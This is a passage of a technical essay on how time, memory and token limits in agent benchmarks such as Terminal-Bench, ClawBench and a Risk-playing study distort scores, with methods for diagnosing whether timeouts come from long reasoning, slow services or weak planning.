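Kelly Buchanan led that release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit behind it, which led to repairs in 28 tasks, and examines how the time limits affect scores. Only four of the 28 tasks got a new time limit. Such repairs had to meet a *feasibility floor*, meaning that the reference solution and the tests must run reliably within the limits, with at least one and a half times the resources they were observed to need. This guarantees that a task is possible, but an agent may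 still lack the time to find the solution. The reference solution is already written, while an agent may need to read the documentation and try approaches that fail.

Under the standard time limits of version 2.1, more than half of all failed trials ended in a timeout. The share was 68 percent for agents in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 18 percent for those in Google's Gemini CLI. These harnesses ran different models, so the difference isn't due to the harnesses alone. The weakest agents, such as those using the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B, timed out most often.

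A failure that ends in a timeout isn't necessarily a failure for lack of time. An agent that is hopelessly stuck may also keep working until the harness stops it. The share of timeouts therefore gives only an upper limit on what more time could gain:

$$\text{largest possible gain} = (1-p)\,s$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate and $s$ the share of its failures that are timeouts. An agent that solves 70 percent of its trials and times out in half of its failures can gain at most 15 points.

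The harness still ran the tests on the work that timed-out agents left, and that work passed in 11.8 percent of these trials. Those agents had presumably solved the task and were still checking or polishing their work. At that rate, if an agent times out in 20 of 100 trials, scoring every timeout as zero would lower its score by about 2.4 percentage points.

Buchanan and colleagues included only trials that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. They filtered out about 27 percent of the original trials, which had ended in infrastructure failures such as provider outages, login errors and crashed containers. This keeps failures the agent didn't cause out of its record. But longer trials have more time for something to crash, so the filter may have removed a disproportionate number of them, and the true share of timeouts could be higher.

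The choice also affects scores. An agent that succeeds in 70 percent of the remaining trials would score 51 percent if the filtered 27 percent of trials counted as failures.

### Two harnesses and 32 times the limit

Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit in steps to 32 times the original to find out how many timeouts more time would prevent. Agents could still stop as soon as they finished. Because of the cost, only some of the agents were tested this way. Almost no timeouts remained at the largest limit, except with the small Qwen models.

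The clearest result comes from running the same model in both Codex, the harness OpenAI builds for its own models, and Terminus-2, a simple one that comes with the benchmark. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. With limits 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

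Codex mostly helps the model solve the same problems sooner, which is valuable to anyone with a deadline. A developer who saw only the standard scores, however, would probably conclude that it helps the model solve harder problems. Both harnesses ran the models at their highest effort setting, where time is most likely to be short, so the gap might be smaller at an ordinary setting. The comparison also doesn't show whether Terminus-2 took more steps or spent longer on each one.

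More time helped some agents only up to a point. Buchanan and colleagues plot coverage, the estimated chance that at least one of several attempts at a task succeeds, against the time and tokens allowed. The curves for Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B rise with the limit but flatten well below those of the stronger models. Once almost no run is cut short, the agent in its current form can't solve the remaining tasks, at least in the number of attempts it had.

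The curves also show that GLM 5.1 in Claude Code reached high coverage in much less time than GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2. GPT-5.4 eventually reached high coverage too, but it needed far more tokens. A single short limit would make GLM 5.1 look much better than GPT-5.4.

### Lifting the time and memory limits together

In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) used their own harness to run 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2, with and without the benchmark's time and memory limits. Each model attempted all 89 tasks five times in each setting.

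| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 72.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues summarize the gain as 5 to 10 points, a range that fits about half of the 13 models. The average gain across all 13 is 5.6 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so GPT-5.2 almost certainly improved, but Sonnet 4.0 may not have changed. The two weakest models, Sonnet 4.0 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gained the least, as one would expect if weak agents that run out of time would mostly have failed anyway.

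Removing the limits also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.3 led Opus 4.6 by about a point with the limits and trailed it by more than two without them, though both differences are within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 rose from ninth place to fifth. Opus 4.5 scored almost as high without limits as its successor did with them, so comparing those two scores would hide most of the improvement between versions.

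Most companies publish Terminal-Bench 2 scores from runs with the time limits, but the published scores for the Qwen models come from runs without them. A table compiled from the companies' own figures may therefore give the Qwen models an advantage of several points.

The gain can't be credited to the extra time alone, because the memory limit changed too and the two limits affect each other. If a program runs out of memory and crashes, the agent may spend ten minutes finding out why and then choose a slower method that needs less memory. If time then runs out, the log contains a timeout, although the memory shortage caused it.

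To separate the two, an evaluator needs four sets of runs: with both limits, with more time only, with more memory only, and with more of both. Suppose the scores are 70, 73, 71 and 78. More time is worth 3 points by itself and more memory 1, but together they are worth 8. The other 4 points are the interaction:

$$S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{time}} - S_{\text{memory}} + S_{\text{neither}} = 78-73-71+70 = 4$$

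They appear only when both limits are lifted, so they can't be attributed to either factor alone. Gupta and colleagues report the first and last of these four scores.

Their logs do suggest that time mattered. They attribute most of the gain to five tasks that repeatedly timed out with the limits and that the models solved reliably without them. One of these tasks is to build the game Doom for a different kind of processor, and another is to train a text classifier. Going from never solving five of the 89 tasks to always solving them would add 5.6 points to an agent's score, so a few badly chosen limits could account for the whole average gain.

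The audit partly tests whether memory was the obstacle. For two of the five tasks, `gpt2-codegolf` and `torch-pipeline-parallelism`, version 2.1 raised the memory limit and changed nothing else. Success rates rose only slightly, from 15.0 to 18.3 percent and from 8.3 to 10.0 percent, so time is the more likely obstacle in those two tasks, unless the memory increase was too small. The success rate on a third task, `caffe-cifar-10`, rose from 5.0 to 69.2 percent, but the maintainers had changed its time, memory, processors, instruction, environment and tests together.

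Agents don't spend all of the allowed time on the problem. Gupta and colleagues found that repeated calls and slow responses from the model's service used up part of it. Running several tasks on one machine also used up time, because the tasks shared its network connection and nearly every task begins by downloading software. An evaluator who runs more tasks in parallel to save time may therefore shorten the effective limit for each one.

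The reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* contains another example of two changes made together. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, scored 82 percent with the standard time limits. It scored 92.1 percent with both the task repairs for version 2.1 and limits of four hours, about four times the standard. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3 to 75.3 percent. The repairs raised the score of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 12 points without a general increase in the limits, so they could account for anywhere from very little to all of Mythos Preview's improvement.

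### Processors and memory without extra time

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, by Gian Segato, isolates the effect of the machine's processors and memory. Segato ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's specifications to no cap.

Success rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest resource setting to the most generous. Raising resources to about three times the specified amount mainly reduced infrastructure errors, which fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks. The success rate changed no more than could be explained by noise, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. When resources were raised further, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could now use methods that the tighter settings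 had ruled out, such as installing large software packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

In one task, models must fit a statistical network to data. Some start by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of their own code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The memory limit therefore favours models that work without the packages, and readers can't tell this from the score.

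These 6 points don't measure the effect of time limits, which Anthropic mentions only as another possible influence. Subtracting them from the gains that Gupta and colleagues measured wouldn't show how much time contributed, because the models and harnesses differ and the effects may not be additive. Even within Anthropic's study, extra processors act partly like extra time, since a program that compiles in 40 minutes on one processor may need only 20 on two.

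The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in existing software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of a lead of less than 3 points unless both agents' resources were documented and matched.

### Finding the limit by first removing it

For memory, Anthropic recommends a range of settings within which scores don't change by more than the noise. The same idea works for time. The evaluator first runs the agents with far more time than they should need, then picks a limit that would have left the scores unchanged. This bases the limit on how long successful agents take, rather than on the usual starting point of the task author's estimate or the reference solution.

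For coding tasks, a single set of long runs, with the finishing time of each attempt, gives an estimate for every shorter limit $T$:

$$\hat S(T) = \frac{\text{successful attempts that finished within } T}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Here is a hypothetical example with 330 attempts, of which 165 succeed when they have a full day:

| Time limit | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
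| Successes within the limit | 120 | 146 | 160 | 164 | 165 |
| Estimated score | 36.4% | 44.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 50.0% |

A one-hour limit would remove more than a quarter of the successes, while an eight-hour limit would remove only one. These estimates slightly undercount the successes that would remain, because some stopped agents would have left a working solution.

The margin of error is a lenient standard for choosing a time limit. If it is 3 points, the loss from a four-hour limit falls within it. But the table compares the same attempts under different limits, so the five successes lost at four hours are real losses, not an accident of sampling. A smaller trial would have a wider margin of error, which would make even shorter limits look harmless. It is safer to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, perhaps one point, and to check each agent separately, because all five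 lost successes might belong to the same slow agent.

The estimate also assumes that the agents would have worked the same way with a shorter limit. Since version 3.0, released in July 2026, the Terminal-Bench team has told agents their time limit. An agent told it has 24 hours may run tests that it would skip if told it had two hours. The evaluator should therefore rerun the agents with the chosen limit and check whether the scores change.

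Buchanan and colleagues are wary of fitting limits to particular agents. They prefer to set a feasibility floor and check how much the scores change with the limit. A floor based on the reference solution stays valid when new models appear, but a limit based on this year's agents may be too short for next year's, which might work longer on harder problems. They also note that tuning the limit for each task takes many runs and adds another subjective choice.

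These drawbacks are real, but the floor evidently left many agents short of time, given how many failures in version 2.1 were timeouts. If the score is supposed to measure what agents can do, calibrating with ample time seems the better method, provided that the maintainers recalibrate when the agents change.

### Eight hours for everyone

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, uses this method. Segato devised the procedure and ran the experiments. According to the Terminal-Bench team, all 66 tasks now have a flat eight-hour limit, and the leading models rarely or never reach it. Most remaining errors are refusals by the model and answers that exceed its maximum length.

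The maintainers withheld OB-1's score in 2025 for using a flat limit, and now they have adopted one. The two decisions are compatible because OB-1 had a different limit from its competitors on tasks where the limit affected the results. In version 4.0, every agent has the same limit, which is long enough that it seldom affects the results. A generous flat limit doesn't make a short task easier if agents would have finished it early anyway.

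Under the new numbering system, a change in resources requires a new major version and a rerun of earlier trials. This treats the time limit as part of the test, much as the maintainers did in 2025. But comparing scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 can't isolate the effect of the eight hours, because the new version also removed eight tasks and repaired others. Anthropic's model Fable 5 rose from 33.8 to 44.5 percent, while its Sonnet 5 fell from 14.6 to 12.4 percent. All the latest models had solved two of the removed tasks every time. Removing just those two from version 3.0 would lower Sonnet 5's score to about 12.2 percent, enough to explain its whole decline.

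### What a generous limit costs

Five attempts at each of 66 tasks make 330 attempts. If every attempt used its full eight hours, the test would take 2,640 hours of computing time, compared with 27.5 hours at five minutes each. Most attempts probably end much earlier, and the longer limit adds computing time only when an agent keeps working past the shorter one.

Sonnet 5 is the extreme case, using 21.6 billion tokens in its run on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and still occasionally hitting the eight-hour limit. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard page from one of the benchmark's sponsors, lists the costs.

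| Model | Effort setting | Tasks solved | Tokens (billions) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | max | 61.8% | 19.4 | $7,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | max | 58.2% | 1.5 | $600 |
| Claude Opus 5 | xhigh | 53.9% | 6.9 | $6,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | max | 12.4% | 21.6 | $9,600 |

With five attempts per task, Sonnet 5 succeeded about 41 times, at roughly $234 per success, and Opus 5 succeeded about 178 times, at $34 per success. A long time limit allows this spending but doesn't cause it. The model and its effort setting matter more. Snorkel AI warns that the totals aren't adjusted for effort, and the two sources differ slightly on how many tokens Opus 5 used.

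A shorter limit might have saved money on Sonnet 5 without losing anything. But its successor, Sonnet 5.5, used almost as many tokens and finished second on the leaderboard. If its tokens took a similar amount of time, a limit short enough to stop Sonnet 5 early would also have cut off Sonnet 5.5, and nobody could have known before the run which model's extra time would be wasted.

An evaluator can cap tokens or money instead, so that a slow service doesn't count against the agent. The standard run of Mythos Preview had a limit of a million tokens per task. But like a time limit, a token cap can stop an agent just before it finishes. Buchanan and colleagues found that limits on output tokens can considerably change how well agents appear to perform.

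Some tasks have no time limit. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced Challenges, each a single project that would take a team of experts months, such as making the Rust compiler faster. The maintainers expect an attempt to take days and cost at least $1,000.

In early experiments, Opus 4.8 worked on the Rust compiler for 12 hours without significant improvement. Agents also wasted time by running the full set of tests, which could take over 20 minutes, when a few specific tests would have been enough. Headroom calibration may not work for such projects, because a compiler can always be a little faster, so there may be no point after which extra time stops raising the score.

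### When a tight limit is right

A short limit is appropriate if the work itself has a deadline, such as ten minutes to repair a failed website. The limit should then be based on that deadline rather than on the running time of a reference solution.

Rewarding efficiency for its own sake can also make sense. Anthropic notes that tight limits favour agents that write lean code quickly, while generous limits favour those that make good use of heavy tools, and that both are legitimate things to test. A developer who changes a harness every day may need results within the hour, even if short tests sometimes make a harness look better when it is only faster. In all these cases, an occasional run with ample time would show how many failures the limit causes.

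Outside coding, there can be a practical reason for a short limit that doesn't apply to work on a repository. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as booking appointments and filling in job applications, on 144 real websites, and limits each run to 30 minutes. A person who wants a restaurant table is unlikely to wait eight hours for an agent to book it, and the table may be gone by then.

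GLM-5 reached the time limit in 69 of its 153 runs. It completed 37 tasks and failed 116, so timeouts could account for up to 59 percent of its failures. That share is similar to those in Terminal-Bench. GLM-5 came third of eight models, and four more successes would have put it second.

More time would probably not have produced them. Zhang and colleagues found that two other models took more actions in failed runs than in successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically used 64 tool calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, and Gemini 3 Flash used 45 and 74. Many of the failed runs were stuck in loops, such as repeatedly trying to get past a website's bot defences. An agent in such a loop would mostly use another half hour to keep trying the same thing.

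Other models rarely used all the time they had. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its runs itself, after an average of only 13 tool calls per task, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite became idle in 131. Finding out whether GLM-5 was different would require rerunning its 69 unfinished tasks with a longer limit, as the audit did for Terminal-Bench.

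## Tracing a timed loss to planning, execution or slow service

A rerun of GLM-5's unfinished tasks would be an example of diagnosis by substitution, in which the evaluator changes one part of the setup, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the failures go away. In a timed test, the obvious parts to change are the time limit, the model that makes the plans (the *planner*), the model that turns them into individual actions (the *executor*), and the company that serves the model. Each change supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, as a 2026 study of the board game Risk shows.

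### Risk with three timers

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, Ekne (2026) had language models play Risk, a game in which players place troops on a map and conquer each other's territories. The first to control 65 percent of the territories won. An agent had 90 seconds to plan its turn, 15 to place new troops, and 90 to execute the turn, which could include any number of attacks.

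In the main experiment, four models played 32 games against each other, and each did its own planning and execution. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 games, GPT-5.1 won 6, Claude Opus 4.7 won 4 and Kimi K2.6 won 2. If all four had been equally strong, the probability of a result at least this uneven would have been about 0.000015. Gemini won 10 of the first 16 games and 10 of the last 16, so its lead didn't come from one lucky streak.

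Ekne ran another 32 games to find out how much of the lead came from planning. In these games, Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper and faster model, executed every planner's plans. Claude's plans won 10 games, Gemini's and GPT-5.5's won 8 each, and Kimi's won 6. If the planners were equally good, a result at least this uneven would occur about 82 percent of the time. Ekne concludes that much of the original spread came from the behaviour of the whole system and not from planning alone.

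These experiments don't establish that Gemini's rivals had been too slow to execute their plans in time and that a fast executor solved this problem, though that may be true.

### Did the spread really shrink?

One of the two results is far from equality and the other is close to it. This doesn't prove that they differ from each other, since both could be chance variations around a value in between. Ekne doesn't test the difference directly, but a chi-square test on the published wins can.

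| Wins in 32 games | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model executes its own plans | 20 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini Flash executes all plans | 8 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Expected in both rows if nothing changed | 14 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The test squares the distance between each observed number $O$ and the expected number $E$, divides by $E$, and adds up the results for all eight cells:

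$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = 2\left(\frac{36}{14}+\frac{1}{7}+\frac{9}{7}+\frac{4}{4}\right) = 10.0$$

With three degrees of freedom, this gives $p \approx 0.019$. If nothing had changed between the experiments, a difference this large would occur about once in 50 times, so the spread probably shrank. The p-value is approximate because the test works best when every expected count is at least 5. Gemini's drop from 20 wins to 8 accounts for about half of the total.

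The OpenAI column isn't directly comparable between the experiments because the model changed from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. In a separate tournament of this game among OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 beat the newer ones. Without that column, the other three still differ between the experiments ($p \approx 0.008$), so the shift doesn't depend on OpenAI's own wins. But changing the OpenAI model could have affected which of the other three won.

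### Why 10, 8, 8 and 6 don't prove equal planners

A high probability under equality means only that the games provided no evidence of a difference. With 32 games, the 95 percent range for the true win rate is about 18 to 49 percent for Claude's planner and 9 to 35 percent for Kimi's. Ekne also had Claude and Kimi play each other with the shared executor, and Claude won 9–7. That result is consistent with a true win rate for Claude of about 30 to 80 percent.

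If the four planners' true win rates were 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent, a test on 32 games would detect a difference at the usual 5 percent level only about 40 percent of the time. Raising this to 80 percent would take nearly 80 games. But the planners are very unlikely to differ as much as the full systems did, because a spread that wide would almost certainly have shown up in the shared-executor games.

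The four entries could also each win about a quarter of the games because the plans had little effect on how Flash played. The entries would then be practically the same player, however good their plans were. This could happen if Flash didn't use the plans, or if some plans never reached it because the planners still had a time limit. A useful control would be Flash playing without a plan, or with a plan written for a different position.

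Even when the executor follows its instructions, swapping planners measures only how useful each one is to that executor. A planner that proposes a long campaign across two continents gains nothing if the executor loses track after three attacks. But a strong executor can make up for a poor plan. Testing the same planners with a different executor would show whether they rank in the same order.

### The cheaper hybrid

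Ekne also ran 15 games among three versions of Gemini, which come close to the missing control.

| Planner | Executor | Wins | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | $6.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | $2.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | $2.08 |

Ekne recommends the hybrid in the middle row because it kept most of the strength at less than half the cost. But the evidence on strength is weak. If the three players were equally strong, their wins would be at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the hybrid may be better than the full Pro version, about as good, or somewhat worse.

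These 15 games are better designed for diagnosis than the 32 with four planners, because neighbouring rows differ in only one part. The hybrid and the all-Flash version share an executor, so the hybrid's 8–3 lead suggests that plans matter. The hybrid and the all-Pro version share a planner, so the hybrid's 8–4 lead suggests that Flash executes at least as well as Pro under this clock. However, neither lead would be surprising by chance. A fourth version, with Flash planning and Pro executing, would complete the design and show whether the benefit of a better planner depends on the executor.

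The 8–4 result also helps interpret Gemini's drop from 20 wins to 8. Gemini could have become weaker when it lost Pro as its executor, or its rivals could have become stronger when they got Flash. The number of wins can't distinguish these cases, since every game has exactly one winner. But if Flash carries out Gemini's plans as well as Pro does, the rivals probably improved.

### A faster executor may also be a better one

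If the rivals did improve, Flash may have helped them by answering sooner, choosing better attacks, or writing its commands more reliably in the required format. Replacing the executor changes all three at once.

Ekne's analysis of 946 turns from the main experiment doesn't separate them either. Gemini conquered at least six territories in 38.7 percent of its turns, compared with 28.9 percent for Claude, 26.7 for Kimi and 23.4 for GPT-5.1. Ekne infers that Gemini was better at turning its time into conquests. But execution had a 90-second limit. If every attack needs its own call to the model, an agent that takes 15 seconds per call can attack at most six times, and every attack would have to succeed for it to conquer six territories. The other models' lower percentages could therefore be due to slow answers as well as poor tactics. Timestamps would show whether an agent stopped attacking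 by choice or because it ran out of time.

The content of the plans suggests that planning may also have helped Gemini. It mentioned the final goal in 58.5 percent of its plans, while no other model did so in more than 3.1 percent. Turns with such a plan gained 5.2 territories on average, compared with 4.1 for other turns. Since nearly all these plans were Gemini's, this is mostly a comparison between Gemini and its rivals, and Ekne doesn't treat it as proof of cause. If attention to the goal had been the main reason for Gemini's success, its planner should also have kept an advantage with the shared executor, but it had none, winning exactly a quarter of those games.

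One way to isolate speed is to slow down a fast executor. The harness could hold back each of Flash's answers until Claude would typically have replied, which leaves Flash's skill and formatting unchanged. In Risk, the board stands still during a player's turn, so the delay uses up time without making the answer outdated. If the slowed Flash did much worse than the normal one, speed alone would be enough to lose games. If it did just as well, the advantage of having Flash as executor would have to come from something else. (The harness should not mention the delay to the model, which might otherwise change its play.)

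### Missing fallback counts

The most direct evidence would be the number of decisions the fallback made for each agent. Ekne lists fallback counts and invalid-move rates among the results to be measured, but doesn't report them in the text or tables. With four players and one winner per game, the main experiment produced 96 losses: 30 for Kimi, 28 for Claude, 26 for GPT-5.1 and 12 for Gemini. The share of these losses caused by the time limit is unknown and could be negligible or very large.

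Ekne describes Claude as running more cleanly than Gemini, which would be odd if Claude had lost most of its games through timeouts. But Ekne gives no figure, and a clean run might also mean one with few illegal moves. Ekne also notes, in discussing GPT-5.1's success against newer OpenAI models, that a live game penalizes overlong planning and the fallbacks it causes. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess without counts of those fallbacks.

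The counts should be separate for each timer. A model that reasons for 40 seconds before every answer would meet the 90-second planning limit but miss the 15-second placement limit every time. It might plan an attack in the east while the fallback put its new troops in the west. The overall fallback rate could be fairly low even if this spoiled every plan, because troop placement is only one of many decisions in a turn.

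### Extending the timer

Ekne used the same main set of limits throughout, so we can't tell from the study how the results depend on them. A simple further run would give the same four models, each executing its own plans, several times as long for each phase. If the wins became more even, the time limits would be a likely reason for Gemini's lead.

Extending the limit for one player at a time would be more informative, since a longer limit may help all four players. If Claude had six minutes per phase while its opponents kept the original limits, a rise in its wins would show that it had been short of time. Extending only the placement timer, then only the execution timer, would show in which phase it had been short.

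Detecting a change in win rate takes many games. Claude won 12.5 percent of its games, and an evaluator would need about 150 games with each limit for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Fallbacks are easier to study because each game in the main experiment had about 30 turns, with several decisions per turn. If the longer limit eliminates an agent's fallbacks but the agent still loses about as often, the timeouts probably did not cause its losses.

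The same method works for other limits. METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI agents, used it in February 2026 when comparing harnesses. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and observations, with a budget of 8 million tokens per run. In Claude Code, the score was still rising as the budget ran out, which suggested that a bigger budget might help. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary result barely changed, and METR concluded that the budget was probably not an important factor.

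A longer time limit would help both an agent that reasons at length and an agent on an overloaded server, so better results under a longer limit don't show why the agent needed more time.

### Long analysis or a slow service

Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) looked into this for a coding benchmark in *VEX-BENCH*. Their agents receive a software project and the identifier of a known security flaw in one of the outside packages it uses. They have 10 minutes to decide whether the flaw affects the project and, if not, why not. The typical project has more than 270,000 lines of code.

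Nine models each attempted 75 cases three times, and 98.2 percent of the runs finished in time. MiniMax-M2.7 timed out in 27 of its 225 runs (12.0 percent) and Kimi K2.6 in 7 (3.1 percent). The other seven models had two or three timeouts in total.

Shi and colleagues inspected the timeouts by hand and found that Kimi's came mainly from long analyses of large projects, while MiniMax's were mostly associated with slow responses from the service. The benchmark counts both kinds of timeout as failures. If MiniMax had been right as often in the 27 runs that timed out as in the runs it finished, its accuracy in judging whether a project was affected would have been about 81 percent instead of 71.1 percent. That would have lifted it from last place to within about a point of Kimi and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

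MiniMax's accuracy also varied more between the three rounds than any other model's, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points. A temporary problem with the service during one round could have caused this, but so could many other things. A count of timeouts for each round would help show whether it did.

All requests went through Microsoft's Azure platform, so the finding of slow responses applies to MiniMax-M2.7 on Azure at that time. The measured durations also include time spent in the harness and tools. An agent can use up 10 minutes with 60 calls of 10 seconds or 20 calls of 30 seconds, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

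An evaluator would naturally rerun Kimi's unfinished cases with a longer limit and MiniMax's through another provider. But a sufficiently fast provider would also let some of Kimi's runs finish, since even a long analysis ends sooner when each token takes less time. If a run finishes after a change of provider, this therefore shows that more speed would have prevented the timeout. To find out whether the original service was unusually slow, the evaluator also has to compare its seconds per token with its normal speed or with other providers.

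### Changing the provider can change the answers

Changing the provider is often not a clean test of speed, because the same model can give different answers through different providers. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI gave several open models the same 198 multiple-choice questions through different providers. Each model's score, averaged over four runs, varied with the provider.

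Some providers returned rate-limit errors, refusing requests because too many had arrived. Others sent back empty or incomplete answers, or stopped the model at fewer tokens than they advertised. When gpt-oss 120B ran on Amazon's Bedrock service through the intermediary OpenRouter, Bedrock didn't receive the correct effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. If such a fault made a model reason less than the evaluator had requested, its answers would arrive sooner, and the new provider would appear faster in a timed test.

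An evaluator should therefore compare the two providers without a time limit before using them in a timed test. If their scores, token counts and reasons for stopping match closely, the timed comparison mostly reflects speed. Epoch AI found that new models tend to have more problems than established ones, so this check matters most when a model has just come out. Some closed models are available from only one company, so a slowed-down run may be the only practical way to study the effect of speed on them.

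METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report exactly how long agents take, because the times vary greatly with the provider and the agent's setup. Its main measure, the time horizon, is based on how long the tasks take people. A good result in a live ranking may also partly reflect fast servers, as Li and colleagues suspected of GLM-4.6.

### Repeating the test at different hours

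Service quality can also vary with the same provider. Anthropic has noticed that its agents' success rates vary with the time of day, probably because traffic and incidents affect response times, though it hasn't measured the effect formally. It recommends running tests at several times of day and on several days to average out the fluctuations.

Timeouts are easier to diagnose when results from different times of day are kept separate rather than averaged. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks at six different times, and 12 of the 120 runs end in a timeout. If the same two tasks time out at all six times, they probably take the agent too long. If all 12 timeouts occur on one Tuesday afternoon, spread over many tasks, the service was probably slow. This comparison requires no extra runs if the evaluator already planned to repeat each task.

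The runs of two competing agents should alternate, like paused and live runs, so that a slow hour affects both.

### What retries hide and reveal

A harness that never retries may record a brief network fault as a failed task. For its comparison of harnesses, METR added retries for requests to the model's service that timed out. Minor timeout problems remained, but METR didn't expect them to affect the result much. It also read the records of tasks on which Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex did far worse than METR's own harnesses. Some of those failures were correct answers that the scoring program had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks, so more time or a faster service would not have helped.

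Retries can help show whether a timeout came from the service or the model, provided the harness logs each attempt separately. If a request fails after 60 seconds and the same request succeeds in 8 seconds on the next attempt, the service was probably at fault. If every attempt runs until it is cut off, the model may need longer to answer. A single pair of attempts doesn't prove much, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

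How to score a request that keeps failing depends on the purpose of the test. In its comparison of providers, Epoch AI retried failed questions up to three times before scoring them as wrong, because it also wanted to measure reliability. For its regular benchmark results, which are about the models, it normally clears all errors before reporting a score.

The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, can count waiting time separately. The institute's *Setting Limits* explains that a *time limit* counts all elapsed time, while a *working limit* leaves out failed requests, the pauses before retries and waits for a free connection. In one of its examples, a task has a working limit of 10 minutes and a time limit of 30 minutes. If an agent reaches the 30-minute limit after 6 minutes of work, it spent the other 24 waiting.

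A slow request that eventually succeeds still counts as working time, so this limit protects an agent from outages but not from slow generation. With some providers, including Azure AI, Inspect also can't detect retries made by the provider's own client software, so it counts them as working time. Background work during a wait doesn't count, however, so a run can last much longer than its working limit. UK AISI therefore recommends always setting a time limit as well. To find the cause of a delay, an evaluator still needs a log of individual calls.

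### Reading a latency log

The log entries below are for four hypothetical answers that all missed a 90-second planning limit. The model that produced them normally generates 65 tokens a second.

| Time lost before the successful call | Wait for first token | Tokens generated | Tokens per second | Total time | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 s | 6,000 | 65 | 94 s | Long reasoning |
| None | 82 s | 900 | 65 | 96 s | Queue |
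| None | 2 s | 900 | 10 | 92 s | Slow generation |
| 75 s, failed request | 2 s | 900 | 65 | 91 s | Service fault and retry |

A log that recorded only the total time would show four nearly identical delays. A 100-second limit would have prevented them all, but only the first is related to how the model reasons.

The second column is harder to interpret when a provider hides the model's reasoning. The harness may receive its first token only after the model has generated thousands of hidden ones, so long reasoning looks like a long queue. The provider's count of generated tokens, which usually includes the hidden ones, helps to distinguish the two.

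### From symptom to confirming run

It makes sense to start with the logs, which are free to reread, and then change whichever part seems to be causing the losses. An agent can also have several problems at once, so if a faster provider removes half of the timeouts, the other half still need an explanation.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming run |
|---|---|---|
| Late answers contain many tokens, generated at normal speed | Long reasoning | Same model and provider with a longer limit |
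| Late answers contain few tokens | Queue or slow generation | Another provider whose untimed answers match |
| Timeouts occur on many tasks at the same hour | Overloaded service | Same tasks at other hours, with the agents alternating |
| Timeouts occur on the same tasks at every hour | Tasks that take this agent too long | Those tasks with a longer limit |
| Total time runs out after little working time | Outages, rate limits or retries | Same tasks with a limit on working time and a generous total limit |
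| One command uses most of the time | Slow or stuck tool | Same task with a separate limit for each command |
| Plans arrive in time, but the limit cuts off the actions | Slow execution | Longer execution timer, with the planning timer unchanged |
| Everything arrives in time, but the agent loses | Poor plans or poor tactics | New planner with the same executor, then the reverse |
| A new executor improves the results | Greater speed, better tactics or more reliable formatting | New executor, slowed to the old one's response time |
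| All planners do about equally well with one executor | Similar planners, plans with little effect, or too few games | Executor without a plan, and more games |
| A longer limit removes the fallbacks but not the losses | Weak decisions; the clock mattered little | Different planner or executor with the longer limit |

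## Testing how well an agent manages its own time

When a log shows that an agent lost because it reasoned for too long, the model may have needed that much reasoning to find a good move, and only a faster service or a longer limit would help. Or it may have found the move early and kept checking it, or used up its time on an easy decision and had none left for a hard one. Those would be failures of *allocation*, meaning how an agent divides its time between decisions and when it stops thinking. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can keep the model's speed constant and vary the time pressure.

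### Three games at four levels of pressure

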